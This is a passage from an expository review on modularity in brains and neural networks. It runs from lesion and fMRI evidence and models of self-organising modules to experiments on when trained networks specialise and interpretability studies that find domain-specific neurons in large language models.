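Whether people *need* this network to solve unfamiliar problems is less clear. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* cites both scans and brain damage as evidence that they do. The largest test on patients found evidence against this. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) asked 227 patients and 165 healthy people to choose the missing pieces of geometric patterns. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, and the effect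 was larger for damage on the right. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple demand network made a difference.

This result is weaker evidence against the network's role than it sounds. Of the 176 patients with available scans, only 23 had no damage to the network, so the comparison group was small. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured "extent" as the share of the *lesion* that fell inside the network, so a tiny lesion entirely inside the network scores 100%, while a huge one that destroys half the network and much else scores far lower. Every patient also had damage on only one side of the brain, which left the other half of a largely symmetrical network intact. The study does give good evidence that the right frontal lobe matters more for this test than the rest of the network does.

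*Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* points out that a brain region might handle many tasks because it contains several groups of neurons, each specialised for something different. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (Jackson, Rich and colleagues, 2025) found that activity in these supposedly general regions depends on whether a rule concerns sounds or sights. However, recordings from monkeys show single neurons in similar regions responding to combinations of task features, which suggests that some of the flexibility exists within individual cells.

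### Does each region have one job?

Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, thinks the search for specialised brain regions started from a mistake. In *Neural reuse* (2010), he argues that new abilities usually evolve more easily by reusing old circuits than by forming new ones, so a typical region should take part in many unrelated activities. He reviewed 1,469 fMRI experiments in eleven domains, including vision, emotion, language, mathematics and action control, and found that a typical region was active in nine of the eleven. The pattern held when he divided the cortex into nearly 1,000 small regions.

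The best-known specialised regions seem to fit this pattern. The fusiform face area, which many researchers took to be dedicated to faces, also responds to cars and birds. Broca's area, long associated with speech, is also involved in preparing, recognising and imitating actions. Anderson concludes that each region performs a low-level operation that many abilities can use, and that abilities differ mainly in which regions they combine. In his data, each domain had its own characteristic pattern of regions working together.

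But pooling results from many people can make separate regions look like one shared region. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, avoided this by locating regions separately in each of 40 people. They first found the parts of Broca's area that responded more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, and the parts that responded more to the made-up words because these were harder to remember. They then tested both on six other tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. The sentence regions hardly responded to most of these tasks. The regions around them responded more to the difficult version of nearly every task, which suggests that Broca's area contains both specialised and general regions.

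The borders vary from person to person, so the same coordinates can fall inside the language network in one brain and the multiple demand network in another. According to *The Extended Language Network*, any region defined by the same coordinates for everyone will inevitably include some neighbouring tissue. This weakens Anderson's reply about small regions, because dividing an averaged map more finely doesn't undo the averaging.

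Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, show how much a group average can differ from individual brains. They scanned ten people for about eight hours each and mapped the side of the frontal lobe. A control network that largely coincides with the multiple demand network covered 36% of this area in the group average but only 25% in a typical individual. In four of the ten people, patches of the language network lay in the middle of the area that the average map assigns to the control network. Those patches responded to language and not to a spatial memory task, and the tissue next to them did the opposite.

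A weaker form of reuse remains plausible. One of Fedorenko and colleagues' two language regions also responded to harder verbal memory tasks. Peter Hagoort, a neuroscientist outside the team, suggested in MIT News' *Brain’s language center has multiple roles* that the language regions might help with music, which the team had not tested. Other studies have since found no response to music. *The Extended Language Network*, with data from 772 people, identified 17 areas outside the core network that respond to language, ten of them below the cortex. A core of specialised regions seems to work with many others, but what most of the others contribute is unknown.

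The obvious objection to Anderson's view that abilities share brain regions is that damage can remove one ability and spare the rest. Anderson answers that computer models without modules can also show narrow losses after local damage, and that even the famous patients often have several problems, with one more noticeable than the others. The philosopher John Zerilli takes the narrow losses more seriously and, in *Neural redundancy and its relation to neural reuse*, explains them by redundancy. If the brain has several similar circuits, and reading uses one while drawing uses another, damage to the first can stop a person reading even though that circuit is not specialised for reading.

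Children who lose half their brain are evidence against a fixed layout. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. Many of these children learn to speak and reason with the remaining half, even when it is the right one, and some reach near-normal levels. Others have serious difficulties, which often depend on the underlying disease, and weakness on one side of the body usually remains. Adults adapt less well. After a stroke damages language areas on the left, matching areas on the right become more active and general control networks help, but the compensation is only partial, according to the review *Dynamic functional reorganization in post-stroke aphasia*. So genes don't seem to tie language permanently to the left hemisphere. But the children's recovery doesn't show that any tissue can do any job, because the right hemisphere has its own version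 of most regions on the left.

### How regions could form without a blueprint

If brain regions have sharp borders, genes may create them by marking out each region separately. Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete proposed another explanation in Nature in 2025, with a mathematical model they call peak selection.

The main example is the grid cell, a neuron that helps an animal navigate. Each grid cell fires at many places as the animal moves around, and these places form a triangular lattice. Grid cells fall into a few groups, or modules, each with its own lattice spacing. This is puzzling because many other properties of the cells change gradually along the tissue, with no jump where one module ends and the next begins.

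MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes the two ingredients of the model, a smooth gradient and local competition. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Some property of the cells varies gradually along a strip of brain tissue. This alone would give a gradual range of spacings. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (2018) found exactly that in simulations of separate networks, each with a slightly different reach of inhibition.
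2. Nearby cells also interact and compete. The mathematician Alan Turing showed that competition of this kind can produce regular patterns, such as a cheetah's spots, from a uniform start.
3. With both ingredients, the interactions favour a few particular spacings (the "peaks"), and a cell's position along the gradient affects how strongly they favour each one.
4. The most favoured spacing wins. As the gradient changes, one peak eventually overtakes another, and the winner changes suddenly.

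A toy example shows how a smooth change can produce a sharp border. Let x be the position along the strip, from 0 to 1. Suppose that a narrow spacing has strength 1 − x, a wide one has strength x, and only the stronger spacing appears at each position. Both strengths change smoothly along the strip, but the narrow spacing appears everywhere below x = 0.5 and the wide one everywhere above it, forming two modules with a sharp border at the midpoint.

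In the model, the modules grow or shrink with the system, but their number stays the same, so the same rules could work in a mouse and a human. The model also predicts simple ratios between the spacings of the modules, and that there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly at the border between modules. Biologists could test the second prediction by looking for such a gene or property.

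The ratios are a weaker test, because other models predict regular ratios too. In *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, linking the separate networks with excitatory connections produced modules whose spacings differed by a factor of about 1.7, even with a ninth as many neurons. *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells* proposed another mechanism that starts from a smooth gradient. Nobody knows which of these, if any, the brain uses. But they all show that a system can have distinct modules without a separate instruction for each one, so the presence of modules doesn't mean that something must have specified them.

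Grid modules are an easy case, however, because they all do the same job at different scales. The model explains why the borders between modules are sharp, but not why one brain region comes to handle faces and another syntax. It also still depends on genes to supply the gradient and the rules of interaction.

### Energy costs or task demands

People could agree on how specialised the brain is and still disagree about why. One explanation is that specialisation helps with the tasks, and another is that it saves energy. Long connections between neurons take up space and need energy to build and use, so keeping neurons that communicate a lot close together saves both. Anderson cites work on the cat, whose 57 cortical areas are arranged in a way that nearly minimises the total length of wiring.

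Simulations have produced modular networks under two different pressures. Salatiello reviews experiments in which networks became modular because their tasks kept changing while the sub-problems stayed the same. In others, the tasks never changed, and networks became modular because connections were penalised. Finding modules in a brain therefore doesn't show which pressure produced them.

If brains are specialised mainly to save wiring, they give little reason to expect that a machine needs specialised parts to be generally intelligent, because the connections in a dense model are numbers in a table and none is longer than another. If brains are specialised because their tasks demand it, the same demands should apply to machines.

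Anderson has some evidence that wiring alone doesn't determine what a brain region does. Of the domains he tested, language used the most widely scattered regions. If any patch of cortex could do any job, language should have stayed in one place to avoid long connections. He infers that local circuits have fairly fixed strengths, so a new ability has to use suitable ones wherever they are.

More brain scans are unlikely to settle whether the brain specialised to save wiring. As far as anyone knows, human-level general intelligence has evolved only once, and every human brain inherits the same kinds of cell and the same tight limits on energy. Nobody can rerun evolution without limits on wiring to see whether a face area still appears, but researchers can run a similar test on artificial networks. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) reports that networks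 with no anatomical constraints can form specialised groups of neurons for complex behaviour, but only when their input is low-dimensional, meaning that a few independent quantities describe it. So a network can specialise without any pressure to save wiring, though the brain may still have specialised because of that pressure.

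## Experiments on when trained networks divide their labour

Researchers can test what makes specialised parts form by experimenting on small artificial networks. They choose the tasks, the number of neurons and the penalty for each connection, then change one of these and train the network again. If the network divides its work among separate parts only after the change, the change is probably the cause.

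### Measuring modules in a wiring diagram

Many of these studies score a network's wiring with a quantity called Q. It applies to any set of nodes joined by edges, once someone has sorted the nodes into groups:

Q = Σ [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

Here m is the number of edges in the network, L_c is the number of edges inside group c, and d_c is the number of edge-ends attached to the nodes of group c. The sum runs over the groups. L_c/m is the share of edges that stay inside the group, and (d_c/2m)² is roughly the share expected if the same edge-ends were paired at random. Q is therefore about 0 when a grouping is no better than chance.

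Two triangles joined by a single edge form a network with 7 edges. If each triangle is a group, it has 3 edges inside it and 7 edge-ends, with three at the corner on the joining edge and two at each of the other corners. Each group contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.179, so Q ≈ 0.36. Moving one of the joined corners into the other group lowers Q to about 0.12, and putting all six corners in one group gives exactly 0. Software finds modules by trying many groupings and keeping the one with the highest Q.

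A high Q shows only that the wiring is clustered. Both triangles might do the same job, or every job might need both of them and the bridge. A network with two densely wired halves has a high Q even while its weights are still random and it cannot yet perform any task. Conversely, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, cite studies in which specialised function appeared in networks without modular wiring. To find out what a group of neurons does, researchers have to read its activity or switch the group off.

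### Changing goals and costly connections

The early experiments used simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. A program creates a population of small random networks, scores them on a problem, copies the better ones with random mutations, and repeats this for thousands of generations.

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used this method to study goals that change in a modular way. In one problem, the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina" may each contain an object. The goal might be to report whether there is an object on the left *and* the right, and later whether there is one on the left *or* the right. With a fixed goal, evolution produced tangled networks. When the goal kept switching between versions with the same sub-problems, evolution produced modular networks. These adapted faster, probably because a network with separate left and right detectors only has to change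 the step that combines them, while a tangled network has to change in many places. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a version simple enough to solve with equations, in which changing goals again led to modules and faster evolution.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and evolved populations of 1,000 networks on the retina problem for 25,000 generations. They ran 50 trials of each of two treatments. One selected networks only for correct answers. The other also selected for shorter total wiring, but in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks.

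| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of patterns answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when "and" became "or" | 65 | 3 |

The networks penalized for connections also performed better, even though the penalty added a constraint. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of total penalty and modularity and found perfect solutions throughout the range. Selection for correct answers alone therefore gives modular networks no advantage. But the perfect solutions with the lowest penalties are modular, and they have fewer connections to get right. Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of length, had much the same effect.

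They also tried a problem that didn't divide naturally into halves because it required information from all eight pixels together. The connection cost still raised Q, though by less. So a connection cost can produce clustered wiring even when the task doesn't call for it.

These effects depend on details of the simulation. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that when mutations add random numbers to the connection strengths, the usual choice, modules appear only in special situations. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that simulated gene networks whose targets kept alternating did not become more modular under any combination of parameters.

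A dense language model gains nothing by using fewer connections, so connection cost is a poor explanation for any modules it forms. Changing goals are a closer match to its training, because one batch of text might contain chess commentary and the next a rental contract, and both need grammar. Salatiello suggests that the result on changing goals may explain why networks that learn many tasks by ordinary training also tend to become modular.

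### Tasks that interfere with each other

In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on 20 cognitive tasks. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at each time step. Groups of the network's units came to specialise in different kinds of processing. *A tale of two lexica*, a study of how networks represent words, compares this result to a better-known one about vision.

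In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained some networks to recognise faces, some to categorise objects, and some to do both. Networks trained on one task did poorly on the other, while those trained on both did well on both and separated the tasks into different pathways. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that the early stages remained shared and only the final stages were dedicated to faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said they had built nothing "face-ish" into the network.

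This result is a direct counterexample to the claim that specialised parts need a designer, although the researchers chose the two tasks and supplied labelled pictures for both. It also supports Woodward and Cowie's suggestion that the brain could develop its face-recognition system through practice.

The usual explanation for why networks divide their labour is interference between tasks. Suppose two tasks share one parameter, w, and task A's error is (w − 1)² while task B's is (w + 1)². Gradient descent on the total error settles at w = 0, where each task has an error of 1. If each task has its own parameter, both errors fall to 0. But if task B's error were (w − 0.9)², a shared value of 0.95 would leave each task with an error of only 0.0025, so separate parameters would reduce the error very little. A network should therefore separate tasks that need different features and share parts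 between tasks that need similar ones.

Some evidence suggests that how much a trained network separates its tasks depends on which tasks it learns. According to a talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide, networks that learned objects together with food or cars separated the tasks less than networks that learned objects together with faces. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 recurrent networks that each learned five choice tasks. Four of the tasks produced largely overlapping activity. The fifth presented its options one after another, so the network had to remember them, and its activity was almost entirely separate from the rest.

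But independent tasks don't always interfere enough for a network to separate them. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* trained recurrent networks to hold two unrelated items in memory. The neurons responded to mixtures of both items, and divided into two specialised groups only when the researchers added a penalty for information the groups shared.

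### Two copies of the same adder

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found that trained networks did not share machinery between two identical tasks. Interference can't be the whole explanation for this separation, because identical tasks require the same computation.

Their method works on single weights instead of neurons. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that multiplies each weight by 1 or 0. They optimised the mask to preserve performance on one chosen job, with a penalty for every weight it was likely to keep. The remaining weights form a small sub-network that is sufficient for that job. Inverting the mask shows what the network can do without those weights.

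The experiments tested whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it uses the same weights when it has to perform one function in two places. The first test used networks trained to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The networks specialised to some extent. The two operations shared many weights near the inputs and outputs but fewer in the middle layers.

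For the second, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d separately. One adder would have been enough for both sums. In a plain feedforward network, the weights that the mask kept for a + b gave 100% accuracy on a + b and 1% on c + d, which is chance. Removing those weights cut accuracy on a + b to 20% but left accuracy on c + d at 94%. The network had learned to add twice, in two nearly separate places. The split was cleaner still in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, even when it received one pair at a time and could easily have used the same adder twice.

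Csordás and colleagues think the difficulty is routing. To reuse one adder, the network has to put both pairs of numbers into the same internal format, send them to the same place, and send each answer to the right output. Ordinary weights have to move information and transform it at the same time, and training rarely finds an arrangement that does both. This is Tooby's problem of translating between specialised programs, but inside a single network. Although the network's parts all developed together, they evidently didn't share a format in this experiment.

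The same weakness limits how well a network generalises. In one test, networks learned to turn commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of moves. After the networks had learned every type of command, the researchers trained a mask to keep only the weights needed for a subset that contained all the rules. The remaining sub-network failed on combinations outside the subset, so the networks seemed to have stored some combinations separately instead of applying general rules. However, training the mask may find a shortcut that works for the subset and discard a more general circuit that the full network uses. The adder experiment is less open to this objection, because the inverted mask shows that the second adder still works without the first.

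Later research on recurrent networks gives more support to the idea that networks reuse components. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* argues that networks build tasks from recurring patterns of activity. For example, a network that has learned to look towards a cue, and has learned "do the opposite" from another task, could combine the two to look away from the cue. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, treat it as established that artificial networks reuse components across tasks, and report that monkeys' brains do something similar. These findings may be compatible with the two adders. Csordás and colleagues had found that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the tasks were, and looking towards a cue uses the same inputs and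 outputs as looking away from it.

### Drawing the boundaries in advance

Unlike the researchers in the earlier experiments, Béna and Goodman divided their networks into parts before training, then tested whether the parts specialised. They made the setup about as favourable to specialisation as they could.

The network had two modules, each with 25 neurons in the main experiment. All the neurons within a module were connected to one another, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules existed. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. If both digits were odd or both were even, the network had to output one of them, and otherwise the other. A neat solution is for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

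For this network Q has a simple form. Each module of n neurons has n² internal connections, and pn² connections run each way between the modules, so the share of connections that stay inside a module is 1/(1 + p). The share expected by chance is 1/2, which gives

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

It ranges from 0, when the modules are fully connected to each other, to 0.5, when they have no connection at all.

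Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate small network to read each digit from one module's activity, disabled one module at a time to see which digit the network then handled worse, and checked whether a module's activity stayed similar when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. For each method, they scaled the results from 0 to 1 and subtracted a module's score for one digit from its score for the other. The network's specialisation is half the gap between the two modules' differences. For example, if one module scores 0.9 for the first digit and 0.3 for the second, and the other module does the reverse, the differences are 0.6 and −0.6, and the specialisation is 0.6.

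All three measures gave similar results. The modules were only weakly specialised even when Q was above 0.4, a level most researchers would call very modular. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections remained between the modules.

Part of this is due to how Q behaves. With 25 neurons per module, a Q of 0.4 still allows about 69 connections each way, for a task that needs one bit. Cutting those to a single connection raises Q only to 0.498, so Q barely changes over the range where the behaviour changes most. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structure, but their practical conclusion holds. A designer can build in what looks like a strong division and still get two parts that do much the same work.

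They then varied the rest of the setup and found several things that made a difference:

- **Separable inputs.** If the two digits were usually the same, specialisation disappeared, because knowing one digit already gave away the other. It was stronger when the two modules had to recognise letters from different sets.
- **Scarce connections.** When each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between them mattered most.
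- **Scarce neurons.** When both modules saw both digits, the size of the modules mattered most. They specialised once a single module was too small to recognise both digits.
- **Outputs.** A shared output layer increased specialisation, as did a narrow layer of five neurons just before the output. With separate outputs, one module often took over the decision, so it had to know both digits.

Specialisation also changed from moment to moment, so a neuron's function can depend on when it is measured. Specialisation collapsed as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate, and if only one digit had appeared so far, both modules specialised in it.

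Scarce capacity removed duplication in both Csordás and colleagues' experiment and Béna and Goodman's, though it produced sharing in the first and specialisation in the second. Csordás and colleagues taught a network a series of tasks and froze the weights used for each. While free weights remained, the network learned the same skill again for each new task, and it reused old weights only once the free ones ran out. Béna and Goodman's network learned to recognise both digits in both modules when it had room to spare, and divided the work between them when it didn't. Plentiful capacity doesn't prevent division, since the two adders formed in a network that had room for both, but it makes the network less likely to divide its work efficiently.

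### Making the parts compete

A designer can also influence the training process instead of the wiring. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (August 2026), Rossigneux and Haroun divided a layer of 512 neurons into a few modules that competed for each image. The program kept the module with the strongest response active and set the others to zero, so only that module learned from its errors on that image.

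Left alone, this kind of competition tends to collapse. A module that is slightly better at the start wins more images, learns more, and ends up winning everything. Rossigneux and Haroun prevented this by adding a term to the usual error:

error = classification error + α × (average H(q) − H(average q))

Here q lists the probability of each module for one image, and α is the weight of the extra term. H is entropy, which is 0 if one module gets all the probability and highest if every module gets an equal share. The first part of the term rewards a clear choice of module for each image, and the second rewards even use of the modules across many images. Neither part uses the images' labels.

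On photographs from 100 classes, the network with four modules reached 57.8% accuracy, against 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between the winning module and the picture's class, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other, rose from 0.036 to 0.649. The maximum for four equally used modules is about 1.39. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same module about three times as often as chance would predict.

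Ablation gives weaker evidence of a division of labour than these numbers do. When Rossigneux and Haroun disabled a module in one layer, accuracy fell by 22.4 percentage points on the classes that mainly used it and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. Disabling an equivalent block of an ordinary network produced a gap of 10.6. The difference was clearer in the next layer, where the gap was 18.2 points for the modular network and 6.8 for the ordinary one. The competition therefore strongly affected which module responded to which class, but in one of the two layers it barely made the modules easier to remove separately. Even in the layer with the larger gap, the other classes lost about 9 points, so disabling a module did not have "little effect on the other parts".

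A control experiment supports the idea that modules must actually compete during training. Rossigneux and Haroun trained some networks with the same extra term but kept all the modules active. The modules still came to favour different classes, but they relied on one another, and the network did badly when only the winner could run at test time. Competition in an early layer reduced accuracy, while in later layers it did little harm and sometimes helped. This is similar to the face network, which kept its early stages in common.

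This method falls between imposed and emergent modularity, because the researchers fixed the number of modules and training determined what each one did. This suggests that step 2 of the four-step argument overstates what the designer must do. The designer may only need to set up the conditions for a division of labour and can leave the assignment of jobs to training.

### What changes with size

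These networks can disprove sweeping claims about how modules arise, but none of them is generally intelligent, so they can't show whether general intelligence needs modules. The network that separates faces from objects without instructions shows that specialised parts don't always need a designer. Training doesn't always produce tidy, reusable parts either, since one network ended up with two adders. These experiments don't show how often either result occurs in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

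In most of these experiments, the researchers also built divisions into the task. The retina had a left and a right half, the digits arrived as two separate images, and the face network had separate labels for faces and objects. Ordinary text has no such divisions marked. A single sentence may require grammar, arithmetic and a guess about what somebody wants, so it isn't obvious that a language model would divide its work in ways people would recognise.

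It is also unclear whether large models are short of capacity. They have millions of times more parameters than a network with two modules of 25 neurons, but they also have far more to learn. A model of any size is under pressure to avoid duplication if its training text contains more useful patterns than it can store. If developers make models bigger without giving them more to learn, that pressure should ease, and larger models might become less neatly organised.

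The failure to reuse parts may be the result least likely to carry over. Csordás and colleagues attributed it to the difficulty of routing information through ordinary weights, and they discuss attention as a possible remedy. Attention handles some of the routing in a transformer because it selects which earlier pieces of text to draw information from. The small transformers in some of their tests still had weights tied to particular combinations, so attention alone is not enough. But those transformers each learned one narrow task, and storing every combination separately is far more wasteful for a model that has to learn thousands of tasks at once.

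## Specialised neurons found inside large language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for a division of labour inside six dense models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral that anyone can download. They tested the models on 46 tasks and concluded that each had formed largely separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, although nobody had built these sets in. They think the division mirrors the one between networks in the human brain.

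In the study, a neuron is a single unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. This part processes each piece of text after the attention part has drawn in information from earlier text. The neuron outputs one number for each piece, called its activation. The smallest of the six models has 1.3 million of these neurons and the largest has 2.5 million.

### How attribution patching works

The direct way to find out whether a neuron matters for a task is activation patching. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace the neuron's activation with the one it had on a different prompt, and see how the answer changes. With over a million neurons, this takes over a million runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

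1. Write two matched prompts that differ in one detail, so that different answers are correct. "The keys on the table" needs "are", and "The key on the table" needs "is".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activation, z, just before the answer.
3. Let M be the model's preference for "are" over "is", measured as the difference between the raw scores it gives the two words. Calculate the gradient ∂M/∂z, which is how much M changes when z changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives this for every neuron.
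4. Score each neuron as (z on the original prompt − z on the alternative prompt) × ∂M/∂z, and add up the scores over all the pairs in the task.
5. Keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that responds to plurals just as strongly but has no influence on the verb has a gradient of 0, so its score is 0. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts also scores 0, however important it is for processing the sentence.

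The score is only an estimate, because the gradient describes very small changes and the swap may be large. If M were equal to z² and the activation fell from 1 to 0, M would fall by 1. But the gradient at z = 1 is 2, so attribution patching would predict a fall of 2. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the two methods on connections between components and found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.27), and attribution patching made effects look about twice as large as they were. *AtP* (Kramár and colleagues, 2024) found that it can also miss important components, for example when large positive and negative effects cancel out. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the swap, so researchers cannot correct it by studying the neuron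 alone.

Han and colleagues therefore checked their lists by ablation, which can reveal neurons that don't belong on a list but not important neurons missing from it.

### What the six models had in common

Of the 46 tasks, eight tested language (such as making verbs agree with their subjects), twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested physical reasoning (such as whether an object will float or sink) and nine tested social reasoning (such as how Wei feels after Ali praises him). A model's results on a task counted only if it got both versions right in at least 60% of pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

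Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one of them. For example, two lists of 100 neurons that share 23 contain 177 different neurons, so their overlap is 23/177, or about 13%. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. So even related tasks share less than a quarter of their top neurons on average, and unrelated tasks share about 6 in 100. The 3.0% overlap between unrelated tasks is still far above the roughly 0.05% expected for two lists drawn at random.

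A clustering program given no domain labels sorted the tasks into four groups that largely matched the domains. The agreement score was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap appeared in all six models.

The ablation test measured how changing the neurons identified for one task affected accuracy on another. For example, the researchers could run the model on a logic problem and change only the neurons listed for addition. They gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the matched logic problem with a different answer. If the model doesn't use its addition neurons for logic, its answer should stay the same. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

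| Domain of the disturbed neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on same-domain tasks (points) | Drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 is somewhat misleading because formal reasoning had more tasks, so it supplied 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to about 19. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the ablation result wasn't statistically significant.

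The size of the drops also depends on what replaces the activations. Activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the Qwen models, Han and colleagues also tried setting the same neurons to their average values, which only removes information. The drop then shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0 within formal reasoning, and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Performance still dropped more on same-domain tasks than on other tasks. But the model could evidently do most of the physical tasks without its top physical neurons, perhaps because other neurons carried the same information.

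When Han and colleagues disabled a larger set of neurons, the top 5%, they could see the effects in ordinary writing. They asked the same Qwen model how a rubber band would change if left in a hot car. With its language neurons disabled, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they disabled its physical neurons instead, it wrote fluently but reached wrong conclusions. This resembles the double dissociations that neurologists look for in patients, although it is a single example.

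The neurons for different domains mostly sit in the same middle and late layers, unlike brain regions, which occupy different places. Only the language neurons are also common in early layers. A search for modules in the network's layout would therefore miss these specialised neurons.

### Could the prompts have created the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain resemble each other. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, and the social tasks often mention people and feelings. The overlap might therefore reflect similar prompts instead of shared reasoning.

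Han and colleagues tested this by running the analysis on GPT-2, a much weaker model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs but in fewer than 10% of the pairs in each reasoning domain. It did worse than guessing on the reasoning pairs because it tended to pick the same answer for both prompts. Its top neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. If similar prompts were enough to produce the four groups, GPT-2 should have shown them too.

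This comparison makes it unlikely that the prompts explain everything. But GPT-2 differs from the other models in size, training data and age as well as in ability, so the comparison can't show that learning to reason produces the division. A better test would follow a single model during training.

The researchers also measured how similar the prompts were in meaning and tried to recover the four domains from those similarities. The best of four measures scored 0.39, half the score for neuron overlap. With prompt similarity held constant, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains.

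The comparison with the brain is weaker. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains according to the brain network they expected each task to use, and they acknowledge that nobody has scanned people's brains during many of these tasks. They also match formal reasoning to the multiple demand network, which in people is active during almost any hard problem. If the models had a counterpart of this network, disturbing it should have damaged physical and social reasoning too, but scores on tasks outside formal reasoning fell by only 3 points on average. The models may therefore be more neatly divided than the brain, at least by this measure.

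### Weaker results from other methods

Earlier studies found less evidence of specialised reasoning. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared how units in each model responded to sentences and to lists of made-up words, a contrast Fedorenko and colleagues had used to study Broca's area. They then picked out the units whose responses differed most. Disabling the top 1% of these units severely damaged the language of all ten models they tested. One model, asked to continue "The quick brown fox", produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did little harm.

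They similarly looked for reasoning units by comparing hard with easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found clear reasoning units in only three of ten models, and social units in four. None of these models had more than 13 billion parameters, so larger models might have done better.

A follow-up with larger models found weaker evidence for specialised units. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 16 models of up to 90 billion parameters. Disabling the units that the contrasts identified did no more damage than disabling random ones. On three tests of social reasoning, disabling the supposed mathematics units did more damage than disabling the supposed social units.

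This follow-up included four of the six models that Han and colleagues studied, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. The method is a more likely explanation. A contrast finds units that respond differently to two kinds of text, whether or not they affect the answer, while attribution patching accounts for their effect on the answer. But Jamaa and colleagues also set a harder test, choosing units with one set of materials and testing them on independent benchmarks of longer stories and mathematics problems. Han and colleagues tested their neurons on different tasks, but those tasks also consisted of matched pairs, many of which the same team had written.

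Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raised a further problem with the contrast method. A few neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, so a search for large differences tends to select them. Setting them to zero can disrupt the whole model, whatever their function. Some of the language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found might be neurons of this kind.

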